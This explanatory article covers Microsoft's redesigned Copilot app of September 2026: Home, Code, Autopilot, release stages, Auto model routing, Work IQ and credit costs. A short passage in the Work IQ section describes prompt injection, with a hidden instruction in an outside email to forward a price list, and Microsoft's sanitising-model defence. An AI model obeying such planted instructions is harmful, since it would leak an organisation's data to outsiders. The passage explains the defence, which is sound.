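# Microsoft's redesigned Copilot app of September 2026: Home, Code, Autopilot and built-in Office

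## Copilot before the redesign

Copilot is Microsoft's brand for its AI assistants. On September 25, 2026, Microsoft announced a new version of the Copilot app for office work. It combines Home, a starting page for questions and delegated tasks; Code, a tool that builds small applications from a written description; Autopilot, an agent that keeps working in the background; and Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Several of these parts grew out of separate products with their own teams, and the app itself came from a merger that Microsoft had begun only six weeks before the announcement.

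### Microsoft 365, tenants and licences

Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes Word, Excel, PowerPoint, the email program Outlook, the meeting and messaging program Teams, and online storage. Households buy a Personal, Family or Premium plan. Organisations buy business plans with one seat per user. In January 2026 Microsoft reported more than 450 million of these seats, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

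An organisation's first purchase creates a tenant, a closed-off part of Microsoft's cloud with its own users, data and rules. Microsoft describes every tenant as "distinct, unique, and separate" from all others. The tenant is the outer limit on which of the organisation's mail and documents an assistant can read. Each tenant has a dedicated directory of user accounts and groups, and a "work or school account" is an entry in that directory. A personal Microsoft account, such as one used with a household plan, is outside the organisation's tenant.

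A newcomer also needs to distinguish a chatbot from an agent. A chatbot answers a question or writes a draft, while an agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as file search, a calendar or a mail program. For example, a chatbot can suggest which meetings to drop from a crowded week. The agent described in *Copilot Cowork*, a Microsoft launch post from March 2026, reads the user's Outlook schedule, asks what they want to prioritise, proposes changes and, after they approve, declines or moves the meetings itself. Microsoft uses "agent" more loosely in its price lists, where the word also covers Researcher, a tool that mainly compiles long reports.

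At work, Copilot came in two versions. Organisations with an eligible Microsoft 365 plan could use Copilot Chat at no extra cost. Microsoft sells the paid Copilot licence only as an add-on to a qualifying plan, and Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization* lists it at $30 per user per month, paid yearly. The licence mainly adds access to the organisation's own material. According to a comparison from April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), both versions can answer from the web, but without a licence Copilot can use only the work files that users upload themselves. With a licence, it can draw on meetings, emails, chats and files without uploads. Licensed users also get priority at busy times.

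It was harder to tell who had Copilot inside the Office programs. Outlook had it with or without the licence. For Word, Excel, PowerPoint and the note-taking program OneNote, Purdue University's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users* warned that people without a licence would lose it on April 15, 2026. In Microsoft's own comparison from that month, access for unlicensed users depends on a label under the user's name, which suggests that some of them kept it. Administrators assign licences person by person, so two colleagues could find different assistants in the same program. For households, Microsoft includes Copilot in the Office programs with a Personal or Family subscription.

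### The separate Copilots

By the end of March 2026, Microsoft was using the name Copilot for at least 75 things, including apps, features, a keyboard key and a category of laptops, according to *How many products does Microsoft have named 'Copilot'?* (Bannerman, 2026). Bannerman found no complete list, even on Microsoft's own website, and compiled the count from product pages and marketing material. It covers every use of the name, so it is larger than the number of separate assistants. Four products matter for the redesign.

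The consumer Copilot was a chatbot for personal use, free within limits and open to anyone with a Microsoft, Google or Apple account. People could type or talk to it, make images and upload files. According to GeekWire, Microsoft had retired the standalone app for Cortana, its older voice assistant, in 2023 to make way for Copilot. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, led Microsoft's consumer AI work from 2024.

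Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office counterpart, was the name of both a $30 licence and an app that people could open without that licence, even with a personal account. The licensed version relies on Work IQ, Microsoft's layer for finding relevant material in an organisation's mail, meetings, chats and files. By July 2026 the company had sold over 30 million Copilot seats, still a small share of all Microsoft 365 seats.

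GitHub Copilot helps programmers write software. It is part of GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, and had its own subscription, from $10 a month for the Pro version. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft is building a super app*, put its paid subscribers at more than 4.7 million in May. Two months later Microsoft reported 50 million GitHub Copilot users, a much wider group than paid subscribers.

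Cowork was the newest of the four, and the only one that Microsoft conceived from the start as an agent for office tasks. Microsoft built it with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, using the technology behind Anthropic's Claude Cowork. After testing by a limited group of customers, it reached Frontier, Microsoft's early-access program, on March 30. Duke University offered it to its users on May 7 (*Cowork now available in Microsoft Copilot*, 2026). On June 16, Microsoft released it to all customers with the $30 licence (*Copilot Cowork is now generally available*, 2026). Microsoft would charge for use on top of the licence (Neowin, *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork now generally available with usage-based billing*, 2026).

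The older Copilots used different data sources, had different interfaces and gave different kinds of access, as Foley (2026) pointed out in *No Copilot Super App at Microsoft Build but plenty of agentic fodder*. Microsoft first presented them as a single product anyway, but later acknowledged that they were separate but related. By the middle of 2026, in Foley's reading, it was moving back towards a single product, this time alongside a reorganisation.

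### One team, then a plan for one app

That reorganisation dates from March 17, 2026, when Microsoft published two memos to its staff. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Mustafa Suleyman told employees that the consumer and commercial Copilot groups would become one. Nadella put Jacob Andreou in charge of what he called the Copilot experience, which covered design, product, growth and engineering for both home and work. Andreou, who had been a senior vice president at the social media company Snap before joining Microsoft's AI division, now reported directly to Nadella.

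Nadella put Andreou in charge of only the Copilot experience. Ryan Roslansky, Perry Clarke and Charles Lamanna took the Microsoft 365 apps and the underlying platform, and Suleyman moved to building AI models. All five sat on a new Copilot leadership team. The change came days after Microsoft said that Rajesh Jha, the long-time head of its Experiences + Devices group, would step back to an advisory role in July, as CRN's *Microsoft Reorganizes Copilot Team, Names Jacob Andreou EVP Reporting To CEO Nadella* reported. *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by late June Andreou oversaw more than 11,000 people and had eliminated redundant versions of the product.

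The single team's project first became public on May 29, when Herrera reported in Fortune, citing two people familiar with it, that Microsoft was building a "super app", industry shorthand for one app that does the work of several. It would connect GitHub Copilot, the chat function, Cowork and a new agent capability internally called Autopilot. The project's slogan was "Delivering one Copilot", and Microsoft wanted to launch by the end of summer. Users might get a switch between their personal and work Copilots, and would still be able to use each Copilot outside the super app. The sources warned that the plans could change. Microsoft declined to comment.

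Nadella confirmed the outline four days later, on June 2, at Build, Microsoft's conference for software developers. Foley quotes him as telling the audience, "You're going to have Chat, Cowork, and Code all in Copilot," with a release planned for summer. Fortune's *Microsoft moves to remain AI's center of gravity* (2026) reports that he also promised Autopilot as part of the app. Some observers had expected a demonstration, but there was none. Customers in the Frontier program could, however, try Scout that day, the personal agent that Microsoft renamed Autopilot in September.

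Microsoft gave a firmer date on its July 29 earnings call. In the transcript (Microsoft, 2026), Nadella describes Copilot as moving "from chat to Cowork to Autopilots" and promises to combine these with Code in one super app for consumers and businesses "this quarter". Some press accounts reported the date as only "this year". The quarter ended on September 30, and Microsoft announced the app on September 25, so it met the deadline at least with an announcement.

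### The August merger

On August 13, Microsoft began to merge the consumer Copilot app with the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, which it had to do before it could launch a super app. *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* (Herrera, 2026) described the merger as the start of a process that would end in the super app. The merged app did not yet include Code or Autopilot.

The merged app took the name Microsoft Copilot and a new icon, which Windows Central's *Microsoft begins unified Copilot app rollout* (2026) describes as indistinguishable from the old one. Work users noticed little change beyond the web address, which went from m365.cloud.microsoft to copilot.cloud.microsoft. Consumers got an app that looked much more like the office version, with Word, Excel and Outlook accessible from the chat window. Their chats and images carried over, and their files moved to OneDrive,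 Microsoft's online storage, where extra space requires a paid plan. Basic chat stayed free, though GeekWire reported that some people would hit the usage limits sooner than before.

A user can sign in to the merged app with a personal account, a work account or both, and switch between them. Microsoft promised that data would not move between the accounts and that an organisation's security and compliance controls would still apply to work accounts. To show which account is in use, the app gives each kind a different background colour and puts the label "Work" under the user's profile on the web and desktop. Administrators can still restrict personal accounts altogether. Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026) warns that having both accounts in one app makes it much easier to paste company material into a personal chat by mistake. Microsoft's separation governs what its software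 moves between accounts, and a background colour does little to stop a hurried user from pasting into the wrong one.

After the merger, administrators who had excluded the old consumer app from Recall also had to exclude the new one, because the setting did not carry over. Recall is a Windows feature that takes periodic snapshots of the screen so that the user can search them later.

Microsoft staggered the rollout by device. A small group of Windows Insiders, volunteers who test early versions of Windows, went first. The mobile and web versions began to reach users worldwide in mid-August, and the Windows and Mac apps followed from mid-September, though people who opted in could get them earlier. Anyone with the old consumer app on a phone had to download a new one, but most people had to do nothing. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that it planned to start automatically redirecting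 users to the new web address in early September, a little later than first announced, and that some organisations could defer this to late September. It also mentioned a new architecture for the Windows and Mac apps, to support later additions. Those apps had been rolling out for less than two weeks when Microsoft announced the redesign.

### What consumers lost

Most of the features Microsoft removed were in the consumer version of Copilot. Podcasts, which turned websites and uploaded documents into AI-generated audio discussions, ended on August 18. Users who wanted to keep episodes had to download them one at a time before then.

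Deep Research, which searched the web and assembled long reports, also began closing to consumers on August 18. Users could still read their old reports. The nearest replacement, Researcher, was open only to households with Microsoft 365 Premium, so subscribers to the cheaper Personal and Family plans could no longer make new reports of this kind.

The third feature, Group Chat, let several people share one conversation with the chatbot. Microsoft published two incompatible accounts of what would happen to the old conversations. On its main support page for the merger, it said each group chat would become a one-to-one chat containing only the user's own messages, without the other participants' contributions. In *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*, it said that threads, messages and images would not carry over. Microsoft advised users on both pages to save other people's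 images before the change, but if the second account was correct, they needed to save everything.

Copilot Labs, a collection of early experiments, also closed. Press reports, including The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it*, dated all of this to a single day. Under Microsoft's own schedule, however, Group Chat and Labs ended for each user when their account moved to the merged app, and accounts moved in batches from August 18 onwards.

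The mascot was Mico, an animated blob that reacted and changed colour while people talked to the consumer Copilot. Microsoft introduced it in October 2025 as an optional companion for voice conversations and a successor to Clippy, the talking paperclip of Office 97. In August 2026, Microsoft began removing Mico from voice mode in stages and moved it to Learn Live, a tutoring feature. Voice mode remained available. Users' saved colours and looks for Mico did not carry over, and Microsoft advised users who wanted a record of theirs to take a screenshot.

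## What Microsoft announced and what has been released

### The announcement of September 25

Jared Spataro, Microsoft's chief marketing officer for AI at Work, announced the new Copilot on Friday, September 25, 2026, in a blog post called *Introducing the new Copilot with Home, Code and Autopilot*. Executives had shown the app to some corporate customers the Wednesday before, according to Bloomberg and CNBC reports cited in *‘A new OS for work’* (Constantin, 2026).

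Satya Nadella, writing on the social network X, called Copilot "a new OS for work" that would cover every AI model, every kind of device and every task. An operating system (OS), such as Windows, runs a computer and its other programs. Copilot is an app that needs Windows, a Mac, a phone or a web browser to run, so the phrase describes an ambition. Spataro (2026) described the idea more plainly in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* in November, writing that people had been using different tools to ask questions, hand off tasks and build things, and that Microsoft had built one place for all of it.

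In his September post, Spataro presents Home, Code and Autopilot as the app's three main parts. *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (Gibson, 2026) reprints much of the post. In Home, users can ask Chat a question or give Cowork a whole task. Word, Excel and PowerPoint open inside the app under the name Office in Copilot.

At the same time, Microsoft introduced Copilot Managed Runtime, a service that hosts the applications people make. Three smaller features matter for the release dates. Today is a page within Home that picks out the messages, meetings and tasks that need attention. Projects keep together the chats, files and instructions for one piece of work. Workspaces are shared areas where a team works with Copilot.

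Constantin wrote that Microsoft had "launched" the new app, but most customers could not yet use its main parts. Home and Code had not yet reached the Frontier program, and Autopilot was about to enter a smaller test. Some less publicised parts were already available. Millward (2026) reported in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* that Managed Runtime was in public preview and that Fabric IQ, which gives Copilot access to an organisation's business data, had become generally available through Chat and Cowork. Microsoft also planned to release a single catalogue of plug-ins by the end of September.

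### The stages of release

Microsoft gives nearly everything it announces a release stage, which determines who can use it. In a private preview, only customers Microsoft selects can try a feature. A public preview is open to any eligible customer, though the feature is unfinished. Members of the Frontier program get features before general release. Once a feature is generally available, every customer with the right licence can use it.

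Microsoft's *Autopilot rolling out in Frontier* describes a progression from early access, through broader testing, to a fully released and supported feature. The parts of the new Copilot took different routes. Managed Runtime went from public preview to general availability. Microsoft planned to offer Autopilot in a private preview and then in Frontier, but announced Code for Frontier directly. Microsoft also used the Frontier program for small changes. Windows Central reported that Frontier customers could test the merged app's new web address in August, before the standard rollout.

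Microsoft (2026) explains in its release notes for administrators that new Copilot features go to some users in a tenant first and to the rest of the organisation later. Two colleagues with the same licence can therefore see different versions of the app for a while, even after a feature becomes generally available.

The release date can also depend on which Microsoft cloud an organisation uses. American public bodies on the Government Community Cloud (GCC), a separate environment with stricter rules, got Cowork in November, five months after most customers. Microsoft planned to bring it to the more restricted GCC High environment in December.

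Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) criticizes Microsoft for rarely telling readers which licence a new Copilot feature needs. It also warns that a single announcement often mixes release stages, with one function generally available and several others still in preview. A buyer who reads only the headline can easily assume that everything announced is finished.

### Who can join Frontier

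Organisations and households can join Frontier. Employees can take part only if their organisation has joined, which Office Watch advises them to check with their IT department. If it has not, they have to wait for general availability.

Microsoft 365 Personal and Family subscribers can opt in themselves. Microsoft opened the program to them on September 29, 2025, through the web versions of the Microsoft 365 apps, and began rolling out the first preview feature, Agent Mode in Word, the same day. Preview features carry a "Frontier" label, and users can rate them with a thumbs up or down. Microsoft's preview terms apply to these features alongside its ordinary consumer agreement.

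Frontier membership does not include every Frontier feature. To get Autopilot, an organisation in the program also needs Copilot licences, usage-based billing switched on and the security controls Microsoft requires. Microsoft is adding eligible customers gradually, so some that meet these requirements may not have Autopilot yet.

### From September to December

Microsoft's next large set of releases came on November 17, at Ignite, its annual conference for business customers and IT staff. The table compares the September plans with what customers could get after the conference and in early December. The September dates come from Gibson and Millward. The later columns rely mainly on Spataro's Ignite post, Office Watch and Microsoft's monthly updates of October 30 (Microsoft, 2026) and November 30 (Microsoft, 2026).

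| Part | September plan | After Ignite, November 17 | Early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Frontier "in the coming weeks" | Generally available | Generally available |
| Today | Private preview in October | Part of Home; release stage unconfirmed | Release stage unconfirmed |
| Office in Copilot | Part of the new Home experience | Generally available | Generally available |
| Code | Frontier at the end of September; broad availability "in the coming weeks"; preview for Premium and Pro subscribers "later this year" | In Frontier; general availability "in the coming weeks" | In Frontier; preview for some household subscribers; no general release known |
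| Copilot Managed Runtime | Already in public preview | Generally available | Generally available |
| Autopilot | Private preview at the end of September | Starting to reach Frontier customers | Rolling out in Frontier |
| Projects | No date known | In Cowork since October; due in Chat during November | In Cowork; release in Chat unconfirmed |
| Workspaces | No date known | In Frontier | Newer functions in Frontier, due worldwide in December |

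Home was the first of the three main parts to become generally available. It began to reach Frontier customers in October, and Microsoft released it worldwide in November, as it had forecast in its October update. General availability came less than eight weeks after the announcement, and Office in Copilot was released at the same time.

Code has taken longer to release. By October 19 it was rolling out to organisations and individual users in Frontier, according to *Code in Microsoft 365 Copilot is here* (Quickenden, 2026). Two days later, Microsoft's *Copilot Code* (2026) introduced it as a way to turn ideas into working software. In September, Spataro had promised broad availability "in the coming weeks", and used the same words about general availability at Ignite. Office Watch took this to mean December.

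On December 4, Giret (2026), in *Copilot Code in Windows Copilot App is Now Available in Preview for Insiders*, reported that Windows Insiders in the United States and Canada could try Code if they subscribed to Microsoft 365 Premium or Pro. Punto Informatico's *Copilot Code disponibile in anteprima per gli abbonati*, published the next day, also reported a preview for subscribers. Microsoft had promised these subscribers a preview before the end of the year and has begun to deliver it, though only to volunteer testers in two countries. But as of December 5, ten weeks after the announcement, there was no known general release for organisations.

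Frontier customers had been able to use Scout, an earlier form of Autopilot, since June. In September, Microsoft planned only a private preview of the revamped version, so Frontier customers did not get it until November 17. Neither Gibson nor Millward reports Microsoft promising in September to make Autopilot generally available.

It is unclear whether Today became generally available when Home did. At Ignite, Spataro described Today as a new experience inside Home, but in September Microsoft had given it a separate, slower schedule, with a private preview in October and versions for Outlook and Teams to follow.

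The release dates for Workspaces are also unclear. Microsoft's October update listed Workspaces in Home's new navigation pane, which was due worldwide in November, but on November 18 Office Watch still counted them among the features that required Frontier. At the end of the month, Microsoft described Workspaces as the successor to the existing Copilot Notebooks and reported that several new functions had reached Frontier. Copilot could now suggest relevant Workspaces, point out unresolved items and remember a user's working preferences between sessions. Microsoft planned to release these functions worldwide in December. Most likely, a basic version of Workspaces was spreading with Home while the newer functions stayed in early access.

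Microsoft likewise released two of Cowork's November additions only to Frontier. One suggests tasks to delegate, based on the user's email, meetings and Teams chats. The other divides a complex request among several AI models that work in parallel. A third addition, which applies an organisation's colours, fonts and tone to new documents, rolled out in November without a Frontier label. Cowork in the generally available Home may therefore lack functions that Microsoft has already demonstrated.

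In October, Microsoft also gave Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint the same design as the Copilot app. It planned to extend skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for particular kinds of work, from Cowork to Chat in November.

### How much of Ignite was ready

Office Watch, an independent publication about Microsoft Office, sorted the features in the Book of News, Microsoft's official list of Ignite announcements, by whether customers could use them. Many of the list's 59 entries combined several functions at different stages, so Office Watch split the entries into 215 separate features. It published the results on November 18, the day after the main announcements.

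It found that 76 of the 215 features, or 35%, were generally available. Another eight were live but cost extra, so customers could use 84 in total. Just over half, 109, were in preview or restricted to Frontier. Eight more had a future date, and 14 had no date.

The 35% figure is a poor guide to Copilot itself because Ignite covers all of Microsoft's business products. Of the 76 features that were ready, 51 belonged to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, or to other platforms used mainly by developers and data specialists. The other 25 were for everyone else, including security teams, customers of Dynamics 365 (Microsoft's sales and finance software), and people who use Word or Copilot.

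The total also depends on how finely Office Watch divided each announcement. It counted a small Azure setting the same as the whole of Home, and someone else could reasonably get a number other than 215 from the same list. The finding that most of the new features were unfinished is more reliable. Office Watch listed 131 features as in preview or still to come, and it would have had to misclassify dozens of them for that finding to be wrong.

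Office Watch identified Home and Office in Copilot as two practical additions for people who work mainly in Microsoft 365. It noted that Microsoft had announced both before.

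## Home, the starting point for questions and delegated tasks

Home opens with a single prompt box. A switch in the box sets whether a request goes to Chat or to Cowork, and a setting called Auto picks the AI model.

Chat and Cowork also share a navigation pane, which contains plugins, automations, Workspaces, Projects and one searchable history for both. A meeting recap from Chat and a long task for Cowork therefore appear in the same history.

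### One customer, from question to plan

Microsoft's training material for Cowork gives the example of an account manager who has a customer meeting in two days. The information she needs is scattered across emails, a summary of the previous meeting, a spreadsheet of usage data and several Teams chats.

Suppose she starts by asking Chat, "What did we promise this customer last time?" Chat finds the meeting summary and the emails that followed it, and answers in a few sentences. She can ask a follow-up question or have Chat draft a reply to the customer. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* distinguishes Chat, which produces content and insights within one conversation, from Cowork, which completes work in several steps by acting for the user. That distinction became less clear in October, when Microsoft included taking actions among the things Chat can do.

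Now she also wants a briefing, an analysis of the usage data, slides for the meeting and a follow-up plan. She can describe the goal once in Cowork, whereas in Chat she would have to ask for these one at a time and put them together herself. According to Microsoft's instructions for new users, Cowork shows an indicator while it is thinking, a message whenever it loads a skill and a line for each step, such as creating the presentation. It has built-in skills for Office documents, PDFs, email, scheduling and long research reports, among others, and users can add up to 50 of their own, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026). The finished files go to OneDrive, and she can edit them inside the Copilot app.

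Cowork asks for approval before it takes actions that affect other people. If the plan includes a follow-up call, she sees a preview of the invitation before Cowork sends it. The same applies to emails and Teams messages.

Approval is less strict for automations, which are Cowork tasks that start on a schedule or after an event, such as an email arriving. By default, Cowork prepares a draft and waits for approval, but users can decide how much each trigger can do without it. An automation runs under the user's account and can read only what that user can read.

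### How Auto handles a request

Auto is the default setting, and Microsoft recommends leaving it on for most work. It makes up to four choices about a request.

Copilot first chooses a model. It offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Spataro describes Auto as balancing quality, speed and cost among them. The available models change quickly. In the week before Ignite alone, Microsoft added GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 to Cowork, according to its *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026).

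The second choice is effort, roughly how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Cowork users have been able to set this themselves since August. Microsoft's notice to administrators, reproduced in DeltaPulse's *Microsoft Copilot* (2026), lists Light for simple tasks, Medium for everyday work and High for complex analysis. Medium is usually the default, and a level the user chooses stays set for later tasks. In November Microsoft began to let Auto adjust the level, at first only for Frontier customers. Auto should then give little effort to looking up the date of the customer's last order and more to the usage analysis.

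Third, Auto may recommend moving a request from Chat to Cowork. When the account manager asks Chat for her briefing, analysis, slides and plan, Copilot shows a card offering to send the prompt to Cowork. If she accepts, Copilot carries over the prompt and what Microsoft's *Home* (2026) calls the "relevant Chat context", so she doesn't have to explain the task again. Microsoft doesn't say how Copilot decides what is relevant. If the chat included an important detail, such as a discount the customer must not hear about yet, it would be safer for her to repeat it.

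The version of Copilot that Microsoft released in November is more cautious than the one it first described, because the user still has to agree before a task moves to Cowork. In September, Millward reported that Copilot would soon route requests to Chat, Cowork or Code on its own.

The fourth choice applies inside Cowork, and so far only for Frontier customers. For complex work, Auto divides the task among subagents, additional agents that each handle one part at the same time. In the example, one might analyse the spreadsheet while another reads the emails and a third goes through the open sales opportunities. Each subagent can use a different model. Auto then combines their results into one finished product. Microsoft gives the example of a competitive analysis in which Cowork researches every competitor in parallel and returns a single brief.

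Splitting the work saves the most time when the parts don't depend on each other, as with the competitors. A customer briefing is harder to split because its sources may conflict. The emails may give one renewal date and the sales records another, and a subagent that has read only the emails can't detect the difference. Microsoft describes the combining step only in outline, so it is unclear whether Cowork would detect it either, and the account manager should check the date.

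### The model behind Auto

Auto uses Microsoft-Decision-1.1, a small model that Microsoft also sells to software developers, to choose the effort level. Decision models like this one select from a fixed list of options and do not write text. In an example from Microsoft (2026), a customer complains of being charged twice, and software must route the complaint to billing, technical support or account management before anyone writes a reply. A large language model could also do this, but more slowly and at a higher price, and an agent may make hundreds of such decisions in one task.

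The first version, Microsoft-Decision-1, came out in October. Given a question and a set of options, it assigns each option a calibrated probability (Jaloza, 2026, *Microsoft-Decision-1*). If the calibration is good, options that the model rates at 80% are right about 80% of the time. Developers can set a probability threshold above which the software acts and below which it asks a person. In Cowork, the question is presumably something like how much effort the next step needs, with the effort levels as the options.

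Version 1.1 of the model builds on Gemma 4 26B A4, an openly available Google model, while the first version built on Qwen3.5-9B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Microsoft reports that version 1.1 averaged 78.8% accuracy on 102 benchmarks with more than 385,000 questions, none of which it had used in training, and led in seven of nine categories of ability. Version 1.1 is more than twice as fast as its predecessor, which was 35 times as fast as GPT-6 Sol in Microsoft's October comparison. It also accepts images. Developers pay from $0.042 per million input tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and nothing for output.

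Much less is known about this model's work inside Copilot. Microsoft says it sets the effort level for every step of a Cowork task, but does not make clear whether it also picks the AI model for each step or decides when to show the card that recommends Cowork. There are no known figures for how often Auto sets the right level, or how much time and money it saves compared with leaving everything on Medium.

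The 78.8% benchmark average doesn't fill that gap. The model got about one question in five wrong, but the questions covered many kinds of decision, and choosing an effort level is unusual because there is often no single right answer. Too much effort wastes credits and time, while too little can produce a poor briefing, and the average doesn't show which mistake Auto tends to make.

### What Work IQ finds, and for whom

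Copilot also has to find the account manager's material, since good routing would be of little use to her without it. Work IQ finds material for every part of the app. It uses mail, meetings, chats and files, along with information about the people a user works with, and it keeps a memory that carries over between sessions and products.

In November Microsoft widened the range of sources Work IQ can use. It now includes customer records from Dynamics 365 and data from Power Platform, Microsoft's set of tools for building business applications (Koesmarno, 2026, *Business Applications in Work IQ is now generally available*). Finance and operations records are still in preview, according to *What's new in Work IQ at Ignite 2026* (Microsoft, 2026). Work IQ can also read the transcript of a Teams meeting during the meeting. The customer records matter most for the account manager, because open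 opportunities and support cases often never appear in her email.

Another addition covers the organisation's reporting lines, headcounts and skills, and how the company defines them. Microsoft's *Copilot that understands your organization* (2026) suggests questions such as who in a department has machine learning experience, or how the number of staff under each manager compares with the company's guidelines.

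Existing permissions limit all of this. If the account manager can't open a contract, Work IQ won't use it in her briefing, and a colleague with wider access may get a fuller answer to the same question. Microsoft enforces these limits outside the language model, so even a prompt that gets the model to ignore its instructions can't make it reveal a file it never received.

However, this protection depends on permissions being set correctly. If someone mistakenly shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, few employees would have found it on their own, but with Work IQ, they might find it just by asking a question about pay.

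Documents and emails can also carry prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a text in the hope that an AI system will obey them. An email from outside might, for example, contain a hidden instruction to forward the price list. Microsoft can have a separate model rewrite the content into a harmless version before the agent sees it. This model has no tools, so it can't send or change anything. Microsoft says this helps against such attacks but does not promise that it stops all of them.

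### Fabric IQ and the meaning of "revenue"

Fabric IQ covers the figures that companies keep in databases and show in reports. It relies mainly on semantic models, which are sets of definitions that software uses to interpret the tables in a database and calculate figures from them. Millward reports that Fabric IQ brings more than 20 million of these models from Power BI, Microsoft's reporting software, into Chat and Cowork.

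*Models Are Everywhere. Your Context Isn't* (Nopanen, 2026) illustrates the need for it with a management meeting. The sales director reports quarterly revenue of 14.2 million, finance has 13.6 million, a regional manager has a third number from an old spreadsheet, and the company's AI agent confidently gives a fourth. If everyone, including the agent, used the definition of revenue behind the finance reports, they would all get the same number. The account manager might have the same problem with her customer's spending, since "spending" could mean signed contracts or paid invoices.

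A shared definition is useful because it makes answers consistent, but it doesn't make them correct. If an invoice is missing from the database, everyone at the meeting will get the same wrong figure.

Microsoft groups Work IQ and Fabric IQ with two other services, Foundry IQ and Web IQ, under the name Microsoft IQ. *Introducing the new Microsoft IQ* (Kesselman, 2026) describes it as a platform that brings a company's knowledge and data together for its agents.

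### What Microsoft claims for accuracy

Microsoft's Spataro makes a large claim for Work IQ, writing that it gives "accurate, efficient answers that traditional APIs can't match", but he gives no figures to support it. An API is a standard way for one program to request data from another. Microsoft also promises more accurate answers to questions about the organisation, but sensibly adds that the answers improve with the quality of the data the customer supplies.

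Work IQ offers software developers three tools, called fetch, retrieve and ask. In a small speed test for Microsoft's *Hypercharging Work IQ with Decision APIs* (2026), an employee had a decision model pick the tool for each of 13 questions and compared this with sending every question to ask. The routed answers arrived first on 12 of the 13 questions, and the median time was 5.6 seconds with routing and 22.3 seconds without it. The difference is large, even for so few questions, and it supports the general idea of using a small model to direct the work. But it doesn't show that Work IQ finds the right email, which is what the account manager needs to know.

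### Today

Chat and Cowork usually wait for a request, but the Today page checks mail, calendar, Teams, meetings and Cowork tasks without one. It shows the user what they have missed and separates what needs attention now from what can wait. It also prepares drafts and proposals, such as a reply to an email or a change to the schedule, for the user to approve on the spot. On the morning before her meeting, the account manager might find that the customer has asked for an earlier start, with a reply and a new calendar entry ready for approval.

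Cowork has a related feature that suggests tasks below its prompt box, but it starts work only when the user picks one. In Today, Copilot has already prepared a draft before the user gets involved. That saves a step, though a person who approves twenty ready-made drafts in a row may read the last few less carefully than if they had asked for them.

Today is the least finished part of Home. At Ignite, it was still in private preview for Frontier customers, in the Copilot app and Outlook, and Microsoft warned that the design could change.

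### Projects and Workspaces

The account manager will need the same material again next quarter. Home has two places to keep it. A Project is for one person's work with Copilot, and a Workspace is for a team.

In a Project, she can collect her Chat conversations and Cowork tasks about the customer, add relevant files and meetings, and write instructions once, such as to give all prices in euros. New chats and tasks in the Project start with this material. Copilot searches it before the rest of her Microsoft 365 data, which should make it less likely that another customer's figures end up in the briefing. The Outputs list shows the files her tasks have produced. She can share those files with colleagues, but the Project itself is for organising her own work. Projects are now generally available in Chat and Cowork.

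If a support engineer and a lawyer join her to negotiate the renewal, a Workspace makes more sense. Its members see the same files and who is working on them. Copilot tracks what is new and what is still open across all the documents. The Workspace's memory holds key decisions, tasks and preferences, and users can ask what it contains, which could help a colleague who joins late. But a wrong entry, such as a decision the team later reversed, could affect answers until someone notices.

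### Which model did the work, and what did it cost?

Auto chooses a model for people, but they may not know which one it used. In July, Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Model Picker Changed* found that Microsoft appeared to be hiding the names of specific GPT models from many users, although some organisations could still select Claude Opus by name. Office Watch's *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in Word?* says Microsoft explains poorly what the choices in Word do.

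Knowing which model did the work matters most when something goes wrong. If the briefing contains an invented figure, the account manager would like to know which model to avoid next time, and with subagents there may be several candidates. Microsoft's list of what users see while Cowork works includes the skills and the steps, but not the model. GitHub Copilot's Auto setting does show the model when the user hovers over an answer, according to GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026). The tyre maker Michelin turned Auto off by default in September after three days of measurements based on routing traces, as Masseboeuf reported in *Why we turned Copilot's Auto mode off by default* (2026). That was apparently GitHub Copilot's Auto, so the decision is weak evidence of how well Home routes requests.

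Cost is the more serious half of the complaint. The $30 licence covers everyday Copilot work without usage charges, while Cowork uses credits that cost about a cent each (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). When the account manager accepts the card recommending Cowork, her employer therefore pays extra for a request the licence would have covered. Microsoft earns more if she accepts, and it doesn't mention a price in its description of the card. Effort levels have no fixed cost and are only a rough guide, since credits depend on the work done. Model responses and tool calls both use credits, so splitting a task among several subagents may well cost more than using one agent, unless Auto gives the simpler parts to cheaper models.

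Users can check how many credits they have used and how many remain, and administrators can set spending limits per person or group. But the balance shows what a task cost only after Cowork has done it.

Auto is optional, which is Microsoft's answer to the worry about hidden models. Employees can select an OpenAI or Anthropic model by hand, and in Cowork they can also set the effort level. The organisation decides which models appear in the list, so some employees may have little choice. Manual selection also doesn't tell those who stay on Auto, as Microsoft recommends, which model they got. If her employer allows it, the account manager can choose a Claude model for the briefing and know which model wrote it, but she would presumably give up the mix of models that Microsoft advertises as Auto's main advantage.

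## Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside the Copilot app

The briefing and slides that Cowork makes for the account manager open inside the Copilot app, and she can correct them there by hand. A year earlier she would have needed Word and PowerPoint for that. Office Watch's *Microsoft's Copilot Super App* (2026) points out that this reverses the usual arrangement, in which Copilot had long been a panel inside the Office programs. The panel is still there, so a person can use Excel and Copilot together from either app.

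### From side panel to editor

In September 2025, *Copilot Chat comes to the Microsoft 365 apps* (Patton, 2025) announced that Microsoft was bringing the chat panel to all users of Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and OneNote at work. The panel could answer questions about the open document and draft text for it.

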